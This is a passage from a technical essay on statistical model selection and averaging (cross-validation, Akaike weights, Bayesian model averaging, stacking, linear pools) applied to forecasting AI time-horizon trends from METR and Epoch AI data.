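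The line's lead of 1.09 fails both conditions. A frontier trend in AI also has far fewer than 100 data points, so the standard error would be unreliable even for a lead that passed the test. Vehtari's reassurance about small leads applies less here because it concerns new data that resemble the old, and these two candidates diverge after the data end.

### The dispute over leave-one-out

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, object that leave-one-out does not conclusively support a simple law, even when infinitely many data agree with it perfectly. In one of their examples, exactly half of a long series of yes/no outcomes are successes. One candidate fixes the chance of success at one half, and the other estimates it from the data. They convert the two elpd values into weights by exponentiating them and rescaling the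 results to sum to one. According to their synopsis, the weight of the true law, a chance of one half, approaches 0.731, not 1, as the series gets longer.

The limit arises because the flexible candidate has to estimate the chance of success from the other outcomes, which lowers its log score by about $1/n$ on each prediction. When $n$ is large, the total loss over all $n$ predictions is about 1, so the weight of the true law is about $e/(1+e)=0.731$. The same loss of about 1 per parameter underlies AIC. In the synopsis's other examples, the choice of prior can also matter. With some priors, additional observations that agree perfectly with the law reduce its weight.

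Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, reply that the objection assumes one of the candidates is true, which is almost never the case in practice. They also don't recommend those weights and prefer stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast predict held-out data best. They add that in the examples the flexible candidate's estimate converges on the value in the simple law, so the two candidates end up making the same predictions and it hardly matters which one the analyst uses. In an earlier blog post, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Vehtari wrote that he was surprised to see the weights so far from one half.

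Vehtari and colleagues consider another limitation more serious. Leave-one-out uses the observed data as a stand-in for future data, so it fails if future data contain things the sample doesn't. Suppose failure is possible but rare, and an analyst has seen only successes. Every held-out prediction then supports the claim that failure is impossible, and stacking gives that claim a weight of 1 after only a few observations. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), on the other side of the debate, make the same complaint in *Rejoinder*, arguing that two white swans should not be enough to establish that all swans are white.

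Gronau and Wagenmakers, who work in mathematical psychology, compare models to learn which theory the evidence supports, while Vehtari and colleagues want good predictions. When two nested candidates score about equally, Vehtari and colleagues usually prefer the larger one, provided that it has sensible priors and has passed checks against the data, because the smaller one may understate the uncertainty. For AI trends, this would mean forecasting with the bent curve, or with an average, because the interval is much wider, even though AICc ranks the line first. They also argue that the choice is unimportant when the predictions are similar, but this does not apply to a distant forecast, because nested candidates can agree where there are data and still differ elsewhere.

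### The unit left out decides the question

In METR's data, an AI system makes about eight attempts at each task, similar tasks form families, and the systems follow one another in time. An analyst could hold out a single attempt, task, family or system.

| Left out | Question answered |
|---|---|
| One attempt | Will this AI system succeed if it tries the same task again? |
| One task | How will it do on another task from a familiar family? |
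| One task family | How will it do on a new kind of task? |
| One AI system | How would another AI system from the same period do? |
| All later data | How will AI systems released later do? |

Leaving out single attempts is a weak test, because seven other attempts at the same task usually stay in the data. A curve that passed through every task's success rate would predict the left-out attempt well but might be useless for a new task. Leaving out a whole task has a milder version of the same problem if a closely related task stays in the data.

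The choice also affects the standard error. Sivula and colleagues point out that scoring each group's results jointly gives only one score per group. They expect the number of groups, not observations, to determine how the uncertainty estimates behave. METR's suite has about 80 families, so an AI system with 1,800 recorded attempts may still have fewer than 100 useful observations.

Some candidates make no prediction for a new unit, such as a new person or AI system. To test predictions about new people, *Probabilistic Inference*, a psychological study of how people judge probabilities, fitted its candidates to 15 people and predicted the sixteenth. One candidate gave each person unrelated parameters, so it made no prediction for the sixteenth and could not be scored. METR's standard success curve has the same limitation because it gives each AI system its own horizon and slope. Predicting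 the next system requires a second model of how horizons grow over time.

In a growth trend, each AI system is one data point, so ordinary leave-one-out leaves out one system. The analyst then predicts a system from mid-2024 using systems released in 2025. As Gronau and Wagenmakers put it, leave-one-out uses the future to predict the past. For most points, this tests how well a candidate model predicts a point between its neighbours, which is much easier than predicting what comes after the last one.

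### Testing a forecast

To test a forecast, the analyst has to hide everything after a certain date. In leave-future-out cross-validation with an expanding window, the analyst fits the candidate to the first $m$ points and scores its prediction for the next one, then adds that point to the data and repeats. The score is

$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

For forecasts further ahead, the analyst scores a later point instead of the next one.

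The bent curve has three coefficients and an unknown scatter, so fitting it requires at least four points. The seven constructed AI systems therefore allow three forecasts, each six months ahead.

| Data used | System predicted | True value, in doublings | Line's prediction | Bent curve's prediction | Line's lead in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems 1–4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 1.07 |
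| Systems 1–5 | 6 | 6.3 | 5.71 | 5.76 | −0.60 |
| Systems 1–6 | 7 | 7.1 | 7.03 | 7.55 | 0.82 |

The line leads by 1.28 in total. But in the first two forecasts the candidates predict almost the same value, and their scores differ because the line's prediction has a narrower distribution. This improves the line's score when the prediction is close, as with the fifth system, and worsens it when both candidates are far from the observed value, as with the sixth. Only the seventh system really tests the bend. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.6 for the total, though an estimate from three numbers is unreliable.

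None of these forecasts reaches two years ahead. To test a two-year forecast, the analyst would have to fit the candidates to only the first three systems, and the bent curve passes exactly through any three points. Real trends have the same problem. Epoch AI's line for reasoning systems covers less than two years of releases, so nobody can have tested a two-year forecast from it yet.

Sivula and colleagues say the statistics of such tests are unfinished. Unlike in ordinary leave-one-out, the scores come from fits to different amounts of data, so they are not interchangeable. They also depend on one another in a different way.

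Gronau and Wagenmakers argue that Bayesian comparison already contains this kind of test. The probability of the data under a candidate before fitting, which BIC approximates, is a product of one-step-ahead predictions:

$$p(y)=p(y_1)\,p(y_2\mid y_1)\,p(y_3\mid y_1,y_2)\cdots p(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

The logarithm of the marginal likelihood is the expanding-window score with $m=0$. The first few factors depend almost entirely on the prior, and with a dozen points they can dominate the total. The product is also the same whatever order the data are added in, even from the newest system to the oldest, so it doesn't specifically measure forecasting ability. Dropping the early factors makes the score depend on the order and removes most of the prior's influence.

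Even with an expanding window, a candidate's score can be too favorable if the analyst designed the candidate after seeing all the data. For example, the analyst might fix a break date before the refits because the later points rose faster. Revised data are another problem. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent AI systems by up to a quarter, and forecasters working before then had only the old values. The cleanest test is to publish a forecast in advance and score it later.

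### Which curve links task length to success

The choice of success curve has gone through most of these kinds of comparison. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest candidate. He suggested that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, which gives

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h}$$

where $t$ is the task's length and $h$ the 50% horizon. Such a curve would arise if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

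METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered the ratio between them, 0.25, to be within the margin of error. He drew his curve over METR's charts for six AI systems and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve overall, with one parameter instead of two. He did not compare the fits formally but said someone should.

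Gus Hamilton did so in January 2026 with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, $k$:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The Weibull curve has a constant failure rate when $k=1$ and a failure rate that falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Ord (2026) reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were mostly around 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for humans, which led Ord to give up the constant rate. The Weibull curve was bound to fit at least as well because it includes the constant rate as a special case, but $k$ was significantly below 1 for every AI system.

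That does not prove that AI systems become more reliable as they work. In his first paper, Ord noted that tasks may differ in how hard they are per minute. If they do, averaging over them gives a curve that falls more slowly than it would under a constant failure rate, even if the rate is constant within each task.

Hamilton also used BIC to compare the Weibull with METR's logistic curve. Both have two parameters per AI system, so the penalties cancel and the comparison depends only on the likelihoods. Ord describes the fits as similar, with the logistic slightly ahead, but he reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. For tasks much shorter than $h$, the chance of failure is roughly $(t/h)^\beta$ on the logistic curve and $0.69\,(t/h)^k$ on the Weibull, so a modest difference between the exponents changes the predicted chance of failure on very short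 tasks by a large factor. Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, and concludes that the 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

In a March 2026 note, METR widened the comparison to about a dozen alternatives, including the Weibull, curves with thicker tails, a logistic curve whose success rate never exceeds 99.5%, and smoothing methods that assume no formula. It did this partly because AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks. If a curve predicts 99.9% success and the system succeeds only 90% of the time, the likelihood drops so sharply that the best fit becomes much flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

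METR showed how strong this effect is by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better than the model's real performance, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

METR then scored the candidates by leaving out one AI system's attempts at one task family at a time. It refitted each curve to the remaining data, predicted the system's success rate on each left-out task, and measured the errors by log score and squared error. The logistic curve with one slope for all AI systems did best on both measures. According to METR, estimating a separate slope for each system adds noise that outweighs the benefit. The shared slope may also have had a small advantage, because other systems' attempts at the left-out family could still help to set it. The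 Weibull curve, most of the other logistic versions and LOESS, a local smoothing method, scored about the same.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable candidates still differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. The table compares three of them. METR published the horizons after correcting for errors in the task lengths, along with the percentage change the correction made. Undoing that change gives the uncorrected values, and each curve's formula then gives its 99% horizon.

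| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 19 seconds | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 2 minutes | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 8 seconds | 6.8 hours |

The largest and smallest estimates of the 50% horizon are half a doubling apart, but those of the 99% horizon are four doublings apart, a factor of 16. The held-out scores give little help with the 99% horizon because telling 99% success from 97% takes very many attempts at easy tasks. They are also a limited check on the 50% horizon of the strongest AI systems, because the suite has few tasks that long and none over 30 hours.

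The last column shows the effect of errors in the task lengths, which cross-validation cannot detect. Task lengths come from human completion times or researchers' guesses, and METR estimates that about 80% of single human times fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. To correct for these errors, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a data set without errors. After the correction, the three 50% horizons are within about 15% of one another, so much of the disagreement between the curves may come from errors in the task lengths. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain. Because the held-out tasks contain the same kind of error, a curve can predict them well and still give a horizon that is too long.

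Task selection affected the estimate more than the choice of curve did. When METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, its standard estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the removed tasks included a few long research-engineering tasks on which the system had done very well.

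## Turning scores into weights and one forecast

To combine rival forecasts, an analyst first converts the models' scores into weights that add up to one. Analysts commonly use four conversion rules. The rules start from different inputs, and a weight of 60% does not mean the same thing under each.

### Akaike weights

The simplest rule needs only a table of AIC scores. If $\Delta_k$ is the distance between candidate $k$'s score and the lowest score, the candidate's weight is

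$$w_k=\frac{e^{-\Delta_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

Taking the exponential of minus half the gap undoes the factor of $-2$ and the logarithm in AIC, so each candidate's weight is proportional to its likelihood after the correction for overfitting. A candidate 2 points behind the leader gets 37% of the leader's weight, and one 10 points behind gets less than 1%.

The same formula works with BIC or AICc. In the earlier example with 12 points and one possible break, it gives these weights:

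| Criterion | Lower score | Weight of the line | Weight of the broken line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | Break, by 0.87 | 39% | 61% |
| BIC | Line, by 0.10 | 51% | 49% |
| AICc | Line, by 6.13 | 96% | 4% |

The rule treats the gap between two scores as exact, although the scores are noisy. If chance moved the AIC gap by up to 2 points in either direction, the broken line's weight could range from 36% to 81%.

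Tsou and colleagues use Akaike weights to compare six distributions for 13 waiting times between one patient's epileptic seizures. Five of the distributions get between 12% and 32% of the weight, and the exponential gets only 0.6%. They warn against reading a weight as the probability that a distribution is the true one. The weights measure each distribution's support relative to the others, so they would add up to 100% even if all six were badly wrong.

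### Bayesian model averaging

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, argue that analysts who pick one candidate and carry on as if it had generated the data end up overconfident. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) keeps all the candidates and weights each by its posterior probability:

$$w_k=\frac{q_k Z_k}{\sum_j q_j Z_j},\qquad Z_k=\int L_k(\theta)\,\pi_k(\theta)\,d\theta$$

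BMA requires a prior probability $q_k$ for each candidate and a prior distribution $\pi_k$ for that candidate's parameters. Analysts often set the prior probabilities equal, but they can also set them by judgement. The marginal likelihood $Z_k$ is the average of the likelihood $L_k$ over $\pi_k$. With two candidates and equal prior probabilities, the first candidate's weight is $B/(1+B)$, where $B = Z_1/Z_2$ is the Bayes factor. BIC approximates $-2$ times the log of the marginal likelihood, so the broken line's 49% is a rough BMA weight that does not account for the width of the priors.

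The width of a prior can affect a model's posterior probability more than the data do. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a parameter whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. Normal priors with standard deviations of 10, 100 and 1,000 are all practically flat over that range, so the parameter estimates hardly change. But raising the standard deviation from 10 to 100 or 1,000 cuts the candidate model's posterior probability by a factor of roughly 10 or 100, respectively. The wider prior puts more of its probability on values that fit the data terribly, which lowers the average likelihood.

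The seven constructed AI systems from the introduction show the same effect. The estimate of the bent curve's extra coefficient $c$ is 0.029, with a standard error of 0.024. Suppose the analyst gives $c$ a normal prior centred on zero, gives each candidate a prior probability of one half, and treats the scatter as known.

| Standard deviation of the prior for $c$ | Typical change in the growth rate every six months | Weight of the bent curve |
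|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 doublings per half-year | 49% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 doublings per half-year | 14% |
| 3 | 6 doublings per half-year | 2% |

The systems in this example gain about one doubling every six months. Someone who chose the widest prior to be neutral would be claiming that growth could easily speed up or slow down by six times that amount every six months. The bent curve's forecast is the same under the two wider priors, because the seven points outweigh either prior, but its odds against the line fall by a factor of ten. BMA therefore needs a defensible prior for every parameter the candidates do not share.

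### M-closed and M-open

Whether a weight can be a probability of truth depends on the list of candidates. Statisticians call the situation M-closed if the process that generated the data is on the list, though nobody knows which candidate it is. It is M-open if the analyst knows that the true process is not on the list and cannot write it down. (In an intermediate case, M-complete, the analyst could specify the true process but uses simpler candidates because it is too unwieldy.)

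In the M-closed case, a BMA weight is the probability that a candidate is true, given the priors. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, point out that BMA software usually starts from equal prior probabilities, on the assumption that one of the candidates is true.

AI trends are closer to the M-open case, in which none of the candidates is true, since no simple curve is likely to be exactly right. Each candidate then has zero probability of being true, even though the weights still add up to one. As data accumulate, BMA, like BIC, settles on the candidate closest to the truth, meaning the one with the smallest loss in expected log score. That candidate may be a good choice if the analyst can use only one. But a mixture of several wrong candidates often predicts better than the best of them, and BMA eventually puts nearly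 all the weight on one candidate.

### False certainty when every candidate is wrong

BMA can also give nearly all the weight to a candidate that isn't the closest to the truth. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, studied the problem because biologists kept finding implausibly high posterior probabilities for evolutionary trees. They found that when all the candidates are about equally wrong, the method tends to give one a very high probability and reject the others.

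Two candidates without free parameters show why. One is a normal distribution with mean 3 and the other a normal distribution with mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the true mean is 3.5, they are equally wrong and a sensible weight for each would be one half. Each data point $y$ adds $3.5-y$ to the log of the Bayes factor. These additions average zero, but after $n$ points their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$, so the log Bayes factor tends to drift further from zero in one direction or the other as data accumulate. A log Bayes factor of only 4.6 is enough to give one candidate a weight of about 99%.

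| Data points | True mean 3.5: one candidate gets over 99% | True mean 3.4: the worse candidate gets over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18% of data sets | 5% |
| 46 | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 65% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 0.05% |

In the last column, the candidate with mean 3 is slightly better. BMA eventually finds it, but false certainty becomes more common up to about 46 points before it becomes rare. Yang and Zhu describe the method as becoming overconfident before it becomes reliable.

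With a dozen AI systems, the danger is smaller than the table suggests, because rival trend curves are much closer together than these two candidates are. In the seven-system example, the difference between the held-out log scores of the line and the bent curve has a standard deviation of about 0.4 per point, compared with 1 here. With that spread, 12 points would very rarely produce a gap of 4.6 by chance. The danger is greater when comparing success curves, because that comparison uses about 1,800 attempts per AI system, and small differences per attempt can add up to a very large Bayes factor.

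*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, 2020) documents this overconfidence in two prominent applications, one in economics and one in neuroscience. The posterior probability often concentrated on one model even though other measures of fit or forecasting ability did not strongly favor any model, and a moderate change in the data could shift that probability to a different model.

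A more specific failure arises when the candidate models get the scatter in the data wrong. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted regressions that assume equal scatter everywhere to data whose scatter varied. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted to worse models with more parameters. Time horizon estimates also have unequal errors, and are much less precise for the strongest AI systems than for older ones. An analyst who ignores this may take a few imprecise recent points as evidence for a bend in the trend.

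One remedy, known as BayesBag, is to recompute the posterior weights on many resampled versions of the data and average the results. If the weight shifts from one model to another between resamples, the average divides it between them. A reader recommends the method in a comment on the blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), which discusses Oelrich's paper.

### Weights from held-out predictions

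Pseudo-BMA, the weighting that Gronau and Wagenmakers used in their critique of leave-one-out, replaces the marginal likelihood with the leave-one-out score:

$$w_k=\frac{\exp(\widehat{\text{elpd}}_k)}{\sum_j\exp(\widehat{\text{elpd}}_j)}$$

The rule takes one total score per candidate, and its weights can be read like Akaike weights, as relative predictive support. It is much less sensitive than BMA to wide priors, because every prediction comes from a candidate already fitted to the other points. In the seven-system example, the line's lead of 1.09 gives it 75% of the weight. Like Akaike weights, however, the rule ignores the uncertainty in that lead, which had a standard error of 1.08.

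Pseudo-BMA+ partly accounts for this error by using a Bayesian bootstrap. The analyst draws a random share for each of the $n$ data points, with the shares adding up to one, and uses them to reweight the held-out scores. Each draw gives every candidate a new total, and these totals give a new set of weights. The final weights are the average over thousands of draws. Averaging pulls the weights away from 0 and 1. Here it lowers the line's weight from 75% to about 71%.

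Stacking does not score the candidates separately but scores the mixture as a whole:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_{w}\;\sum_i\log\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p_{ik}\Big)$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the density that candidate $k$, fitted to the other points, gives to point $i$, and no weight may be negative. The input is therefore a table of held-out densities, one for each candidate at each point. Suppose candidate A gives nine of ten points a density of 0.4 and the tenth a density of 0.01, while candidate B gives all ten a density of 0.2. A has the higher total, and pseudo-BMA gives B a weight of only 4%. Stacking gives B 15%, because a small share of B raises the mixture's density at the point A predicts badly.

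A stacking weight is a model's share in the best available mixture, and it makes sense in the M-open case because the calculation doesn't require any candidate to be true. In the example with means 3 and 4 and a true mean of 3.5, the stacking weights approach one half each as the data accumulate. If one candidate is exactly true and the others predict differently, stacking gives it all the weight in large samples, because no mixture can predict better than the true model on average.

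*BayesBlend* (Haines and Goold, 2024) also implements hierarchical stacking, in which the weights vary with a feature of the data point. An analyst could give one success curve more weight on short tasks and another more weight on long ones. This requires estimating at least two numbers per extra candidate, which is realistic with thousands of attempts but not with a dozen AI systems.

### Stacking with few points

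On the seven constructed systems, stacking gives the line 100% of the weight and the bent curve none. The two candidates make such similar predictions within the data that mixing them gains almost nothing, so the best mixture puts all the weight on whichever is slightly ahead. If the analyst drops the scores of the first and last systems, the bent curve gets 100% instead. Under pseudo-BMA, the same change moves the line's weight from 75% to 43%. Stacking also gives the line 100% when it uses only the three one-step-ahead forecasts from the last section.

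A zero weight from stacking is therefore not evidence that a candidate is false. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out scores vary a lot in small samples and can make the weights unstable, and they suggest putting a prior on the weights when there are many candidates. A prior also helps when there are few data points. If every split between the line and the bent curve starts out equally likely, the line's average weight is 58% with all seven scores and falls only to 48% without the first and last. These weights are more stable because the prior keeps them close to their starting value of one half, which is reasonable with only seven points.

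Tsou and colleagues chose Akaike weights over cross-validated ones because, they argue, data on waiting times usually contain too few observations for cross-validated weights to be reliable. Akaike weights come directly from a formula, without optimisation, so they cannot jump from 0 to 1 when two curves with close scores switch rank. They are still affected by AIC's bias in small samples.

### How the rules performed in simulations

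Yao and colleagues compared the rules on simulated data. In their simplest test, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, and the eight candidates were normal distributions with means 1 to 8 and the same standard deviation. They repeated the test 500 times and scored each combined forecast on 200 new points. Stacking predicted better than BMA except at extremely small sample sizes. As the sample grew, BMA shifted its weight towards the candidate with mean 3 alone, while stacking continued to combine candidates. Adding copies of one candidate made BMA's forecasts worse but did not change stacking's.

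The second test used 15 variables that all affected the outcome, with samples of 5 to 200 points. In the M-open version, each of the 15 candidate models contained a single variable. Stacking predicted best, apparently even in small samples. BMA and pseudo-BMA performed about equally well, and both beat selecting a single model, though BMA lost this advantage as its weight concentrated on one candidate.

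In the M-closed version, candidate $k$ contained the first $k$ variables, so the largest candidate was the true model. BMA should be at its best here, but it did much worse than the other averages in large samples. Nearly all the other methods eventually gave the largest candidate a weight of 1. Yao and colleagues blame the parameter priors, which made that candidate look improbable. BMA is optimal on average over data sets whose parameters are drawn from the prior, but the parameters in this experiment were not. Stacking was unstable at the smallest sample sizes.

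Yao and colleagues also found leave-one-out scores to be a poor guide when there were fewer than five data points per parameter. Counting the scatter as a parameter, a straight line has three parameters and needs 15 points, while a line with one break has five and needs 25. Epoch AI's 23 record-setting systems are therefore enough for the straight line but not for the line with a break.

One can also treat the weights as parameters and fit them together with the curves. In a test with three candidate models and 4 to 50 data points, this full mixture predicted worse than stacking and pseudo-BMA+ and took about 30 times as long. The joint fit had too many unknowns for so few data.

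Yao and colleagues also applied the rules to a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells, modelling the chance that a household switches to another well. Stacking gave the largest weight to a flexible curve, but it also gave a weight of 0.09 to a simple curve that is a special case of the flexible one. The flexible curve behaved implausibly at very short distances to the next safe well, and mixing in the simple one reduced the error. Flexible curves are often unreliable at the edge of the data, which is where the forecast of a trend in time begins. A simple curve can therefore deserve some weight even when another candidate includes it as a special case.

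These tests strongly support stacking over BMA when there are hundreds of data points and none of the candidate models is true. With only a dozen points, the evidence is much weaker and favours pseudo-BMA+ or stacking with a prior on the weights.

### What averaging improves

Averaging tends to make intervals more reliable without making central forecasts much more accurate. Tsou and colleagues simulated waiting times and compared Akaike-weighted averages with the candidate with the lowest AIC. With 20 to 100 observations, averaging did not estimate the mean waiting time any better overall. They tested 95% intervals with 50 and 100 observations. When the true distribution was among the candidates, the intervals from averaging contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals from the selected candidate contained the true rate of events at a given moment less than 90% of the time in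 some settings. When the truth was a mixture that was not among the candidates, averaging again improved coverage for the mean, though not to 95%.

Hoeting and colleagues report that BMA gave better predictions on new data in their examples. David Draper, who commented on their paper, examined an example in which the methods sorted liver patients by risk. Of the patients BMA placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% for stepwise selection and 72% for the single most probable model, each with a standard error of 5 or 6 points. Draper called this "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". He suspected that averaging gains little when there are many more observations than variables to choose from, because choosing a single model then does little harm. Data on AI trends have few observations relative to the number of variables, so averaging should matter more.

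### Seven points, eight combined forecasts

The rule affects the centre and width of a combined forecast. The table combines the two-year forecasts from the introduction (38 hours for the line and 92 hours for the bent curve) by averaging them in doublings, the scale of the fit. BMA uses the middle prior from the earlier table.

| Weighting rule | Weight of the bent curve | Combined forecast | Standard deviation, in doublings |
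|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from AIC | 51% | 60 hours | 1.1 |
| Weights from BIC | 52% | 60 hours | 1.1 |
| Weights from AICc | 0.3% | 38 hours | 0.3 |
| BMA | 14% | 43 hours | 0.7 |
| Pseudo-BMA | 25% | 47 hours | 0.8 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 29% | 49 hours | 0.9 |
| Stacking | 0% | 38 hours | 0.3 |
| Stacking, flat prior on the weights | 42% | 55 hours | 1.0 |

The standard deviations come from the variance formula in the introduction, which adds the variance within the candidates to the variance between them. For pseudo-BMA, the variance within candidates is 0.40 and the variance between them is 0.31. The forecasts differ by a factor of less than 1.6, but the standard deviations differ by more than a factor of three. An analyst who reports only the stacked forecast would claim more precision than most of the other rules support.

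The forecast also depends on the scale on which the analyst averages. With equal weights, averaging 38 and 92 hours gives 65 hours, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 59. Tsou and colleagues make the same point about averaging event rates versus their logarithms.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

An analyst who needs a whole distribution, and not only a mean and a variance, has to decide what to average. Averaging probabilities means taking each possible value $t$ and averaging the candidates' probabilities that the outcome will be $t$ or less. Averaging quantiles means taking each probability $p$ and averaging the values that the candidates assign to it:

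$$F(t)=\sum_k w_kF_k(t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad F^{-1}(p)=\sum_k w_kF_k^{-1}(p)$$

All four weighting rules are designed for the first method, which statisticians call a linear pool.

Suppose two equally weighted candidate models predict when AI systems will reach some milestone. Both forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of one year, one centred on 2029 and the other on 2033.

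| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2031 | 2031 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 90% interval | 2027.7 to 2034.3 | 2029.4 to 2032.6 |
| Chance of a date before 2029 | 25% | 2% |
| Chance of a date within six months of 2031 | 6% | 38% |

Averaging the probabilities keeps both peaks. The resulting variance is 5, of which 1 comes from the spread within the candidates and 4 from the distance between them. Averaging the quantiles averages the two centres and leaves out the disagreement between them, so the variance is 1. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two methods always have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance.

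If the candidates are rival claims about how the world works, averaging their probabilities is the natural choice. Each candidate's standard deviation of one year applies only if its own curve is right. If the weights are the probabilities that each curve is right, the mixture follows from the laws of probability. The quantile average peaks at 2031, a date that is unlikely under both candidates, and almost rules out the years before 2029, although one candidate gives them a probability of one half.

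Averaging quantiles is easier to defend when forecasters all describe the same uncertainty and disagree mainly because of errors in judgement. Each forecast is then already about as wide as it should be, so widening the combined forecast to reflect their disagreement would count some of the uncertainty twice. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) tests this on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better whether the probability average was overconfident or underconfident.

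The evidence from expert judgement is less favourable. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* applies quantile averaging to 49 studies in which experts estimated unknown quantities. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the combined distributions were statistically accurate. Quantile averaging gave narrow ranges, but the true values fell outside them too often.

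The gap between the forecasts also helps in choosing between the two methods. If the forecasts centred on 2029 and 2033 had accurate uncertainty intervals and independent errors, their centres would be four or more years apart only about once in 200 cases. This gap therefore suggests that at least one interval is too narrow, which is a reason against the quantile average here. If the centres were only half a year apart, the two methods would give nearly the same interval.

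The result of averaging quantiles also depends on the scale. For the line and the bent curve, the combined median is again 65 hours if the analyst averages in hours and 59 hours if the analyst averages in log hours. Averaging probabilities gives the same distribution either way, because the probability that a horizon is below 50 hours is the same on both scales.

With three or more forecasts, an analyst can also take the median of the probabilities at each date. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that this is equivalent to combining quantiles under certain conditions. The median is better calibrated than the mean if the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Curves fitted to the same dozen AI systems are not independent, so the calibration result offers little support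 for using the median on them.

The linear pool has its own weakness. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, it increases the variance of the forecasts and can lack both calibration and sharpness. If the individual forecasts are already calibrated, the mixture is generally too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan address this in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) by passing the averaged probability through an adjustable curve:

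$$G(t)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_k w_kF_k(t)\Big)$$

Here $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ leaves the combined forecast unchanged, and equal values above 1 make it narrower. In the example, $\alpha=\beta=2$ gives a 90% interval of 2028.4 to 2033.6, between those of the two simple methods.

*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the method to forecasts of when a weather event will happen. The analyst has to estimate $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the weights from past forecasts whose outcomes are known. Meteorologists can collect many of these, but there are none for the date of a one-time AI milestone, so nobody can estimate how much narrower the combined forecast should be than the linear pool.

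## Candidates that predict nearly the same thing

The weight of a candidate depends partly on what else is on the list. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, and five of them are smooth accelerations: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. An analyst who averaged the eight with equal shares would put 62.5% on smooth acceleration before looking at any data. That figure reflects only how many formulas there are for a curve that bends smoothly upwards. (Epoch AI ranked its curves by cross-validation and did not average them.)

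### Listing one idea five times

In Bayesian model averaging (BMA), an exact copy of a candidate gives the data the same probability as the original does. If the analyst gives every candidate the same prior probability, adding the copy doubles that model's total odds against its rivals. Akaike weights and pseudo-BMA weights have the same defect, because they score each candidate separately and then divide by the total.

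Suppose an analyst compares the straight line with the bent curve on the seven constructed AI systems from the introduction, but lists the bent curve five times instead of once.

| Weighting rule | Total weight of the bent curve, listed once | Listed five times |
|---|---|---|
| Akaike weights | 51% | 84% |
| BMA, equal prior probabilities | 14% | 45% |
| Pseudo-BMA | 25% | 63% |
| Stacking | 0% | 0% |
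| Stacking, flat prior on the weights | 42% | 80% |

Under Akaike weights, the forecast for two years after the last data point rises from 60 to 80 hours, even though the analyst has added no data or new ideas.

Adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change stacking's predictions, because stacking scores the mixture as a whole. A mixture with 30% of the weight on one candidate makes the same predictions as a mixture with 15% on that candidate and 15% on its copy. The copy therefore makes no new predictions possible, and the best mixture predicts the same thing as before, although the split of weight between the candidate and its copy is arbitrary.

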